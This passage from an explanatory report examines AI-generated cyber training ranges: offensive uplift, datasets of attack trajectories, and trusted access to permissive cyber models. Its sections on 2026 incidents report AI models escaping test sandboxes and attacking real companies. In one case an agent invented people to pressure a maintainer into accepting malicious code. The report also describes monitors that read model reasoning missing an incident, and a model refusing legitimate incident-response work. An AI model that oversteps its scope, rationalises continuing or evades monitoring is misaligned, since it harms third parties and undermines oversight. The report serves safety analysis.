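However, the 20 million flows all come from one fictional setting over a day or two of attacks, so they don't amount to 20 million independent examples. Only 372 of the roughly 13,000 network addresses belong to the red team, so a badly designed detector could score well by memorising those addresses without learning anything about attacks. Dijk and colleagues also warn that real attacks are subtler than those in exercises and use more varied strategies.

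A recording can't react to a defender's actions either. If an agent decides to cut off a compromised machine, the recorded attack continues unchanged. The data can therefore train software to detect an attack, but it can't show whether the software's response would have worked. Testing the response requires a running network, which Locked Shields provides only once a year. Dijk and colleagues want an environment where developers can run repeatable tests year-round without a human red team, perhaps with automated attackers in a cyber range.

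Generated ranges could largely meet that need. Each range that RangeFactory accepts comes with a working attack, which an automated red team could use against a software defender. The attacker has to be an agent that looks for another way in when it is blocked, because a fixed attack would stop at the first blocked connection and make almost any defender look good.

### Testing on unfamiliar networks

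The central claim about software defenders is that practicing in many generated networks will help them defend one they have never seen. Neither LSPR24 nor the study by Hammar and colleagues tests this. LSPR24 comes from a single exercise, and Hammar and colleagues improved their model with written material about incidents, not with practice in a range. Their result does suggest that a defender can handle incidents outside its training.

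A proper experiment would train one agent on a few networks and an identical agent on hundreds, with the same total amount of practice, then test both on new networks. Deciding which networks count as new is difficult. RangeFactory made every attack chain in four sizes, so if a researcher split its ranges at random, an agent could train on the small version of a chain and be tested on the large version, which contains the same attack. Keeping all versions of a chain in either the training set or the test set would be better, but the same vulnerable program can appear in several chains. The most convincing test would use a network that other people built with different tools, ideally one that a company actually uses.

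### Practising for the wrong attack

The main objection to this training is that an unrealistic range may teach bad habits. Ranges designed for attackers often have little activity apart from the attack, so a defender in one can learn that every alert is real. In a working security operations centre, most alerts are false, and junior analysts spend most of their time on these while trying to pick out the few real ones. An agent trained in a range without false alarms could do more harm than good at Brackwater if it blocked a customer every time somebody mistyped a password.

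Range builders can fix much of this by adding simulated users, routine maintenance and harmless mistakes. They could also run some exercises with no attack, which would be a good test of a blue team.

An exercise can also be too realistic. Glas and colleagues cite several studies in which beginners felt overwhelmed by the amount of information and didn't know where to start. A quiet network with one obvious attack may be a sensible first lesson. But the instructor has to know what the exercise leaves out, which is harder when software generated it.

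A related objection is that most generated attacks depend on planted flaws that are publicly listed. The human-written criminal scenario at CIDeX used none. It relied on ordinary features of Windows networks, which is why the attack could spread to 28 machines. A technician who has practised only on listed flaws may believe the company is safe once every update is installed.

The best reply is that defenders mostly see the results of an attack rather than the flaw behind it. Whichever program the intruder exploits on Brackwater's web server, the next sign of trouble may be a login to the office computer at three in the morning, followed by somebody reading the customer database. Practice in recognising that sequence should help against attacks that start in other ways. The reply is weaker for prevention. A blue team that has to secure the network in advance needs to find the forgotten password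 on the web server, and a range whose generator plants only flaws with a CVE number gives it no practice at that.

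## How the same work could help attackers

To give Brackwater's technician practice against a realistic attack, an exercise has to contain an attack that works. Jiang and colleagues keep a record of that attack for every range they accept, and they suggest that such records could help train attacking agents. Even when a paper reports more than a thousand working attacks, whether this makes real companies less safe depends on what attackers could already do.

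### Uplift and capability

Offensive uplift is the extra attacking ability that a tool gives someone. Suppose a beginner could break into Brackwater in one of ten attempts alone, and in four of ten with range material. The uplift is three extra successes in ten. An expert who would succeed in eight of ten attempts either way gains nothing by that measure. But the material might save the expert a few hours, which also counts as uplift because the expert can use those hours to attack another company.

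OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber abilities measures raw capability, which is what a model can do by itself, without comparison to anything else. According to OpenAI, a model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Constantin reports that the AI Security Institute said the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold.

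A criminal who can't get a model to attack anything gets no uplift from it, however capable it is. Uplift also depends on the skill a user starts with, and even a much weaker tool can give a lot of it to a beginner with no skill. But The Record quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, who wrote that AI tools make large-scale exploitation more likely when "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals" use them. If so, much of the uplift may go to people who were already dangerous.

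To measure uplift directly, a researcher would give range material to one of two similar groups and have both attack a network that neither had seen. Jiang and colleagues did not run such a trial, and neither did Acosta and colleagues. The case that generated ranges help attackers therefore rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A range with a checked attack path contains a working attack.
2. That attack, or the skill of assembling it, works outside the range.
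3. Attackers could not get the same thing as cheaply elsewhere.
4. The saving falls on a step that limits real attacks.

The argument holds only if all four are true. An excellent exploit gives attackers no uplift if they can already download it, and a new one gives them little if they already have plenty of exploits but are short of time.

### What the range contains

RangeFactory's material fits the first premise almost literally. It includes a record of each successful attack and, for every program in the library, a guide to exploiting it, along with any files the exploit needs.

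The guides don't run by themselves, though. They have placeholders instead of addresses, and a person or an agent must adapt each step to the new network. Even with the guides, RangeFactory's agent failed in more than a third of the candidate ranges. Jiang and colleagues also keep the guides, exploit files and attack records apart from the ranges they use for evaluation, so someone who obtained only a range would have three vulnerable programs but no instructions for attacking them.

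ScenarioForge's scenarios contain less that an attacker could use. The participant has to supply the exploit for every vulnerable program, and nearly half the objectives involve only generated material, such as login details for imaginary accounts. Acosta and colleagues warn that the files for rebuilding a scenario need protection because they may contain passwords and flags, but those passwords don't work outside the exercise. An abstract simulator like NASim contains no usable attack.

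The best proof that an exercise can be won is a record of someone winning it, so the premise holds more strongly as validation improves.

### From the range to a real network

Many of the flaws in these ranges are serious. ScenarioForge's catalogue has 294 vulnerable programs, and 242 of them contain flaws with CVE numbers. Acosta and colleagues report that 97 of those 242, or 40%, have flaws on the US government's list of those exploited in real attacks. They found published severity scores for 183 of the programs, and the average was 8.74 out of 10. An exploit for one of these flaws should work on any machine that runs the same version of the software with similar settings.

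The US list records past attacks, however, and does not show how many machines are still vulnerable. RangeFactory's flaws became public between 2010 and 2026, and an exploit for a program that nearly everyone updated ten years ago won't get an attacker into many companies.

Whole chains are much harder to reuse than single exploits. To reuse one of RangeFactory's chains, an attacker would need to find a company running the same three programs, all unpatched and in the right order. If one company in 50 had each program in the right place, and the three were independent, only one in 125,000 would have the full set. The one-in-50 figure is invented, but any plausible figure leads to the same conclusion.

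The skill of assembling a chain might carry over better. RangeFactory is good at choosing flaws that fit together, but an attacker has to work with whatever Brackwater has left open. Knowing exactly what access each flaw gives, or how to recover when a step fails, would be more useful. An agent that practised in ranges could learn both, so the records of past attacks may matter more than the attacks themselves.

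### What attackers can already get

The argument is weakest on whether attackers could get the same material elsewhere. Both RangeFactory and ScenarioForge use vulnerable programs from Vulhub, which anyone can download, and Jiang and colleagues gave their agents public instructions for reproducing the flaws. The 97 flaws on the US list don't strengthen the argument on this point, because a flaw gets onto that list only after an attacker has used it.

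An agent has already tested the 239 procedures in RangeFactory's library, which would save a beginner from many dead ends. But an attacker could pay for the same testing. At the average cost in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, 239 flaws would cost about $660 in model fees, and well under $2,000 even if half the attempts failed.

The premise is stronger for attacks that nobody has published. AgentCyberRange's agents found previously unknown flaws in popular software. Zero Energy's designers planted no route into the network, so a record of a successful run there might include methods that most attackers don't know.

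Recent flaws are also a concern. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the NCSC's advice to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", which suggests that many organisations take longer. A generator that added a flaw to its library on the day the flaw became public would produce a tested exploit while many machines were still vulnerable. Old flaws are safer to publish and work well for teaching beginners, but people who evaluate the strongest models want new ones because a model may have seen the old ones in training.

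### What holds attackers back

Even a new exploit makes little difference if attackers already had easier ways in. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Reusing credentials doesn't require a library of tested exploits. Because these cases happened in tests, they are only indirect evidence about criminals.

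RangeBench suggests another limit. Kimi-K3's success rate more than tripled when the researchers told it which services, flaws and logins it could use. A published range can't supply that information about Brackwater, so the attacker still has to examine the company's own network, which mainly requires time.

The strongest argument for the premise is that a ready-made exploit lets attackers act sooner. The NCSC said in an earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, and so increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. The owners of those systems are already rushing to install updates before someone exploits the flaws, and they would have less time to do it. The premise therefore seems right for flaws that have only just become public, but wrong for most of those in the published ranges.

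### A copy of one company

All four premises can hold for a range that copies a particular company. Suppose Brackwater makes a faithful copy of its network and AEGIS finds an attack path through the copy. The record of that path amounts to directions for breaking into Brackwater. No public site has those directions, and they would save an attacker the time it takes to explore the network. The search could also expose default passwords and loose firewall rules, as it did at CIDeX, and Brackwater's real network would have the same flaws.

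Companies already face this risk when they hire people to attack their networks, because the resulting report has much the same contents, but they know to keep it secret. They may guard a training range less carefully because it looks like a harmless copy that students and contractors can use. Brackwater can remove most of the danger by fixing the faults, but until then it should protect the range about as well as the real network.

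The worst outcome of building a range that copies one company is a break-in at that company. A collection of ranges that aren't modeled on any particular organization is much less useful against a single target. Its main danger is that somebody could use it to train an agent that attacks many targets.

### Attack records as training data

A trajectory is a step-by-step record of what an agent did in a range and how the attempt ended. An attacker who trains a model on trajectories might be able to use it against companies that don't resemble the range, because the model could learn general habits, such as when to give up on an exploit or what to look for after gaining a foothold.

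Jiang and colleagues collected 5,541 trajectories. They started with the guided attack from each of the 1,148 accepted ranges, then had Kimi-K3 attack every range four more times without a guide. Kimi-K3 had full information in two of those runs, a network map in another, and only an address and an objective in the last. This produced 5,740 records, and they removed 199 that were incomplete, duplicated or interrupted by technical faults.

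| What the agent had | Records | Completed the chain | Completed part of it | Made no progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recorded procedure for each flaw | 1,148 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Services, flaws and logins | 2,215 | 55.7% | 18.0% | 26.3% |
| A network map | 1,095 | 19.9% | 32.6% | 47.5% |
| An address and an objective | 1,083 | 15.1% | 31.2% | 53.7% |

Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept the failed runs. Each record includes when the agent reached each objective, so a developer can compare a run that stalled at the second machine with one that got past it in the same range. They say such comparisons may help train attacking agents, but they did not train one, so they measured no gain.

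The records cover only 287 distinct chains, or about 19 records per chain, so a model trained on them could learn those chains well without getting much better at unfamiliar networks.

### Measured gains from training

Two projects from 2025 did measure gains, though on capture-the-flag puzzles rather than whole networks. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models without running any puzzles. They gathered 6,188 solutions that contestants had published and had two copies of a language model act out each one. One copy played the contestant, while the other, which could read the solution, imitated the computer's replies and gave an occasional hint.

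The researchers kept only runs that ended with the right answer and passed several other checks, and trained on 9,464 of them. Their best model's success rate on 323 test puzzles rose from 22.0% (71 puzzles) to 33.4% (108 puzzles).

The same researchers also trained models on records from real software in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They started with 658 puzzles from a public teaching archive, and a language model wrote the files that set up each puzzle in a container. This took half a second per puzzle on average, compared with up to an hour for an experienced person. Of the 658 puzzles, 650 passed the automatic checks in all three trials. Agents then attacked the puzzles, and the researchers trained models on 486 of the successful attempts. Their best model reached 31.9%, a gain of 9.9 points.

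The best models from the two projects differ by only about five solved puzzles out of 323, but CTF-Dojo used about a twentieth as many records as the other project. Records from real machines may therefore be much more useful than imagined ones. The comparison is imperfect because the projects used different puzzles and partly different models to produce the records. If the result holds for networks, automatic range building could matter more for cheaply producing real attack records than for producing exploits.

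Some of the improvement probably came from learning to use the test's tools rather than learning to hack. One of the smaller models in *Cyber-Zero* solved none of the 323 puzzles before training and 16.7% afterwards. Many of the puzzles were at high-school level, so a score of zero suggests that the model couldn't operate the tools correctly. The training records used the same format as those tools, and learning that format would raise the score even if the model learned nothing about security.

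The training also gave attackers little that they couldn't already download. The best *Cyber-Zero* model roughly matched DeepSeek-V3-0324, the open-weight model that generated the training records. An attacker would have gained a smaller model that was cheaper to run, which is a real but modest saving for someone who wants to run thousands of attacks.

In CTF-Dojo, the agents could sometimes consult a published solution as a hint, which raised the number of successes by up to 64%. Zhuo and colleagues removed the hints from the records before training, so some examples showed a model solving puzzles that it might not have solved alone. A student model could in principle learn from such examples to do better than its teacher. RangeFactory's 1,148 guided attacks are similar, since they include many chains that Kimi-K3 failed to complete without a guide. These guided attacks are probably the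 most valuable part of the collection to someone who wants to train an attacker.

### What has changed since 2025

Research on attack records has since moved from puzzles to networks. Jiang and colleagues say earlier collections centre on individual challenges, and they present theirs as data on attacks that continue across several machines. Such attacks are closer to those on real companies. But without a training experiment on the new data, the *Cyber-Zero* and CTF-Dojo results are only a rough guide to its value.

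The 2025 gains are also hard to apply to today's general-purpose models, which have improved so much since then. Both projects started with weak models, and neither shows that training on a few thousand records would improve a model like Kimi K3, which can already complete an attack on a simulated network. Kimi K3 also produced all the unguided records in RangeFactory's collection. An attacker who trained a weaker model on those records might spend a good deal of money and end up with a worse model than Kimi K3, which anyone can download for free.

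The ranges themselves may be more useful for training models than the records. With reinforcement learning, a model could practise in the ranges and improve without a better model to copy. RangeFactory already has many networks and an automatic verifier that checks whether an attack succeeded. Jiang and colleagues report no training of this kind. Such training would need far more computing power than copying a few thousand records, which probably rules out most criminals but not a well-funded government.

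### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Attackers used AI more in autumn 2026, and the reports changed quickly. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that attacks had not yet risen comparably. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, an NCSC post by Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

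These statements don't necessarily conflict. Attacks with AI could have increased while the total changed little, if criminals were using agents for work they previously did by hand. Victims may also have taken weeks to notice and report attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figures for the rise, so its size is unclear.

The NCSC says attackers are using "agentic offensive frameworks", which let a language model run attack tools and decide what to try next. These frameworks began as tools for authorised red teams. Attackers combine them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Martin, one framework was reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven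 Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime, while others gave the attackers a foothold for later activity.

These attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker could already get. Yet the NCSC describes the frameworks as "an uplift in capability". They work faster than people without such tools, search more thoroughly, learn from their failures immediately, and cost little to run on a large scale. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly expects AI to change the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks much more than attackers' goals.

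This can help attackers even without giving them a new method. Brackwater's forgotten password may have been safe for years because no skilled attacker would spend an afternoon on a tile company. An agent that costs a few pounds to run can try Brackwater and a thousand other small firms. The NCSC similarly says that an agent can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

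The findings also suggest that attacks were limited by a shortage of skilled labour rather than of exploits. If attackers had been short of exploits, the rise in attacks should have brought new ones, but it brought familiar attacks at a lower cost. A published range full of old flaws does little to ease the labour shortage, while a well-trained agent would ease it greatly. The attackers in these cases, however, apparently managed with existing models and frameworks.

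The frameworks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier. The evidence could therefore overrepresent clumsy AI-assisted attacks, because investigators are more likely to notice them than careful ones. The NCSC says ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

### The December warning

On 1 December, the NCSC published a second post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It responded mainly to the Zero Energy results, so it is a warning about capability, whereas the November findings came from real incidents. KBY Technologies quotes the agency as saying it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks. Those that lack basic protections are most at risk. The NCSC also said that such attacks would probably be detectable,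 and that the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

The agency expects open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. If they do, many more people will be able to attack companies like Brackwater, but today's range material will help them less. An attacker with a free model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra would have little use for a weaker one trained on Kimi-K3's records.

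### Whether anyone has traced an attack to a range

Neither the NCSC's findings nor the press reports about them trace any attack to a generated range. This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because an exploit for a public flaw looks much the same whether the attacker learned it from a range, from Vulhub or from a blog. A victim also can't tell what data an attacker's model was trained on.

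The closest known parallel is attackers' misuse of red-team frameworks that defenders built. These frameworks do much the same job as the agents that validate ranges, since both carry out attacks from beginning to end. The agent is the part of a range generator most like what criminals already use, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the networks.

The agents in the published generators would probably be less useful to a criminal than the existing frameworks. RangeFactory's validator starts with a tested procedure for every flaw in its path. AEGIS needs permission to inspect every machine before it plans an attack, and a criminal who already had that much access to Brackwater would have little reason to break in.

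## When a simulated attack reaches real systems

An attack agent can harm a real company even when nobody intends it to. RangeFactory's agent attacks every candidate range from start to finish, which is safe only if the agent can't reach machines outside the range. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed or confirmed security tests in which models acted on real systems.

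These cases differ from misuse, in which a criminal uses an agent to attack a victim. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An action doesn't count as a control incident if an outsider planted the instruction. Accidents and misuse may do the same damage to the victim, but the remedies differ. Vetting users does little to prevent accidents, because the people running these tests were already trusted.

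### What isolation has to prevent

Suppose a tester tells an agent that it is in a simulation with no internet access and asks it to read a customer record from Brackwater's database. The simulated shop's web server has failed to start, but a faulty setting lets the agent reach the internet. There it finds the company's real shop, which has the same name and sells the same tiles. An agent that trusts its instructions may conclude that this shop is part of the exercise.

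Realistic ranges make it easier for a model to mistake a real system for a simulated one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that ranges commonly include realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance isn't clear evidence to the model that the target is real.

Isolation also has to protect the tester's computers and keep copies of a range separate. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a sandbox as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI with limited access to external systems. But a sandbox can protect the tester's computers and still let the model reach the internet.

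### The company disclosures

In the first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI reported that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents across six runs.

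In August, Anthropic discovered runs that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. In September, it reported that it had found nothing else as serious in a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests that Irregular built. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* also describes the access as unintentional.

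| Model | Runs | Outcome | How the model treated the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered outside systems | Attacked after it was unable to abort the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company but assumed it was in scope |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Malicious code ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
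| Internal research model | 1 | Entered one company's systems | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The Opus 4.7 case resembles the Brackwater example because Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real website. By the end of July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed anything. The NCSC expects attacks by AI agents to be detectable, but someone has to be monitoring the systems to detect them.

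Other developers had similar trouble. OpenAI reports that a misconfiguration also gave models internet access during tests that Irregular ran and had intended to keep offline. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed a case involving three companies, which The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

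### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI deliberately left the internet connection open because it wanted to measure what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, and because the agents needed to download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which it was allowed to do as a trusted tester.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges in late July. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

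These figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, compared with one in 35 for Sol. The nine runs aren't independent, though, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had created. The internet connection had therefore also broken the isolation between copies of the range, which agents need as much as CyRIS's trainees do.

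On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The team stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, which came from general security monitoring because the test itself had no monitoring for this kind of behaviour. The agents had not tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's other computers.

### Bad setup or bad judgement

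Anthropic first judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. TechSpot quotes the company as calling them a "failure of operational security". On this view, the models attacked real companies because their instructions misled them.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now says that the models reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence so that they could carry on, and acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them.

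The best evidence for the new judgement comes from rerunning the models from points in the original records and changing the information they saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 acknowledge possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to proceed. The internal model's original decision to stop looks less reassuring because it continued in most reruns.

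Better instructions would therefore have helped with some models and not others. None of the prompts in the four incidents specified which systems were in scope, which is easy to fix. But an agent that dismisses signs that a target is real might also dismiss an instruction about scope. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended, and that conclusion doesn't depend on how the models reasoned.

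AISI also blames both the setup and the agents' behaviour. Some prompts contained an error that made the range appear unsolvable within the rules, and AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the range properly. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not clearly been necessary with earlier models. AISI says it was too slow to revisit its decision to allow internet access as models became more capable.

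It is unclear whether newer models are safer. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Anthropic puts the rate for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that they were in a simulation. This time they were, so the test can't show what they would do on a real network. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

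### What testers changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) says the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. It was then able to resume most testing. AISI, which had help from the NCSC, describes this as the first phase of the work.

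An agent with no internet access can't download tools or look up documentation as a human attacker would, so the test may understate its ability. Allowing access only to a list of approved sites is a reasonable compromise. The US guidance recommends this where possible, with a monitored gateway for any traffic that has to leave. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access each time.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had hardened its test environments, added monitoring, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, then added stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging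 Face Incident*.

Monitoring works better when it tracks an agent's actions rather than its explanations. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its incidents. New monitors that watch a run live and can block actions caught the behaviour reliably. Others, which review the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that checked network traffic would have been less likely to make this error.

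Governments have since issued advice that mostly extends ordinary security practice. NIST, NSA and CISA tell testers to expect agents to find misconfigurations often, to use infrastructure once and discard it, and to verify containment before resuming after an incident. Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also advises organisations to rehearse an emergency shutdown, which seems wise given that one of Anthropic's runs lasted 34 hours.

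### Whether automatic generation makes leaks more likely

The more ranges are built, the more likely it is that at least one has a dangerous mistake. If one range in a thousand had an open connection to the internet, and the faults were independent, a collection of 1,148 would have about a 68% chance of containing at least one such range. That rate is invented, but Grynets and colleagues found that models do leave out network segmentation. A model that fails to separate Brackwater's web server from its database could also fail to isolate the whole range.

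In practice the faults would not be independent, because generators reuse templates. RangeFactory used only five, so an error in one could open hundreds of ranges. Faults can also be related without a generator, since all four of Anthropic's incidents involved environments from the same builder. But correcting a shared template once repairs every range built from it.

Validation adds its own risk. RangeFactory's agent failed to complete the attack in more than a third of the candidate ranges. In at least two of Anthropic's incidents, the models had similar trouble reaching their intended targets and then looked elsewhere. Generating ranges therefore regularly puts agents in the situation where they seem most likely to go after unintended targets. The risk should fall once a range has passed validation, because later agents have a route that works. AISI has added checks that its tasks can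 be solved by the intended route.

A program should therefore test isolation after the range has finished downloading its software and before any agent attacks anything. ScenarioForge already confirms that forbidden connections between parts of its network fail. A similar test could have every machine try to contact an address outside the range, and block the exercise if any machine got an answer. This takes seconds and works the same way on every range.

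Human review is a weak alternative. An outside review of Zero Energy's design did not prevent its setup error. Reading the records afterwards is worse, because six runs in 141,006 are hard to find. Someone who read a random thousand records would have had about a 4% chance of seeing even one of the six.

But an automatic connection test would have prevented only some of the 2026 incidents. It should have detected the open connections in Irregular's environments. It would probably have missed the flaw that OpenAI's models used to escape their environment, since nobody knew about it. In AISI's case, it would only have detected a connection that AISI had opened on purpose. *Forget the sandbox* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security industry is looking beyond traditional sandboxes for such reasons, and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who wants systems with "limits we can test".

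Agents can also look for holes that a simple connection test misses. In July, AISI described how its engineers used leading models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. The US agencies recommend testing controls with both people and AI, but using AI only where a stray agent could not harm critical systems. A simple script should therefore test the controls before an agent does.

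All of this evidence is indirect. No published study appears to compare how often generated and hand-built ranges let attacks reach real systems, and the testers attribute the 2026 incidents to misconfigurations, deliberate settings and the models' behaviour rather than to automatic generation. Generation probably lowers the risk per range if every range is tested for isolation, though a large enough increase in the number of ranges could cancel that reduction. Builders could resolve much of this uncertainty with little effort by publishing how many of their ranges fail the isolation test before repairs.

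## Who may use the most capable models

An isolation test protects outsiders from an agent that strays, but not from a person who deliberately uses an agent to attack them. AI companies first dealt with such attacks by making their models refuse to help. During 2026 they put more effort into checking who was asking, and they now give approved users models that refuse much less.

### Why refusals were not enough

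Suppose the builder of Brackwater's range asks a model for a working exploit for the web server, to test the exercise before the trainees arrive. An intruder who has noticed that Brackwater's real shop runs the same server software would send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the simpler example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who plans to attack it.

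A model that refuses everyone hinders defenders, sometimes on minor tasks. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes Anthropic's coding agent declining to look for interesting patterns in some new configuration options. Refusals matter more in an emergency. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted Anthropic's Opus to help investigate. Opus refused because of its security safeguards, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), and Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

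A model that accepts a good explanation can be tricked into helping attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts a 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group convinced Anthropic's coding agent that the attacks were defensive security tests. The agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about thirty organisations, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anyone can type a false explanation, so a company needs evidence from outside the conversation to tell exercise designers from intruders.

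### What approved users get, and what they agree to

Trusted access means giving verified users a model that refuses fewer security requests than the public version. Some refusals come from the model's training, and others come from separate screening software that blocks requests.

*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often the company's models answered requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or developing a chain of exploits. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them. Removing the screening for approved users raised this only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused most requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, answered 95.0%.

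Those percentages measure how often the models comply with requests, not how well they perform. In another OpenAI test, which involved finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than ordinary Sol. Until the autumn, then, approval mostly gave users fewer refusals. That changed in November with GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says beats its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

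In return, users must verify their identity with OpenAI, do only authorised work, sign legal statements to that effect and accept monitoring. Since September, OpenAI has also required individuals to protect their accounts with hardware security keys, small devices that are much harder to steal remotely than a password. The rule is sensible because criminals already buy illegally resold access to commercial models, and an approved account would be worth more to them than an ordinary one.

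Monitoring is probably the most important of these conditions, because an identity check can't show what someone will do next. A qualified consultant could pass every check and then attack Brackwater's real shop. But monitoring requires records, and OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that customers who want the company to keep no data may face limits on the more permissive models. The July version of Anthropic's scheme required users to let the company retain data.

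This is awkward for a company that wants a range modelled on its own network, because the AI company will temporarily hold a record of any attack path the model finds there. Customers have shown that they care about such records. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports an angry reaction when OpenAI told some approved users that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. OpenAI then said they could still opt out of training, and that it would use the data only to prevent abuse.

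The contract also puts some of the risk on the customer. If someone uses an organisation's approved login in breach of the rules and a third party suffers a loss, the organisation has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. A bank has lawyers who can assess that risk, but a university department that wants to run one exercise a term may not have anyone to ask.

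### OpenAI's scheme from February to December

OpenAI has repeatedly opened a new model to a small group and then let more people in.

| 2026 | Model | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | Verified users, with more permissive models by invitation |
| April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Some defenders of critical infrastructure |
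| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users of Daybreak Red |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | A small number of Daybreak Red customers |
| December | GPT-6.2 Cyber | Eligible customers, as early access |

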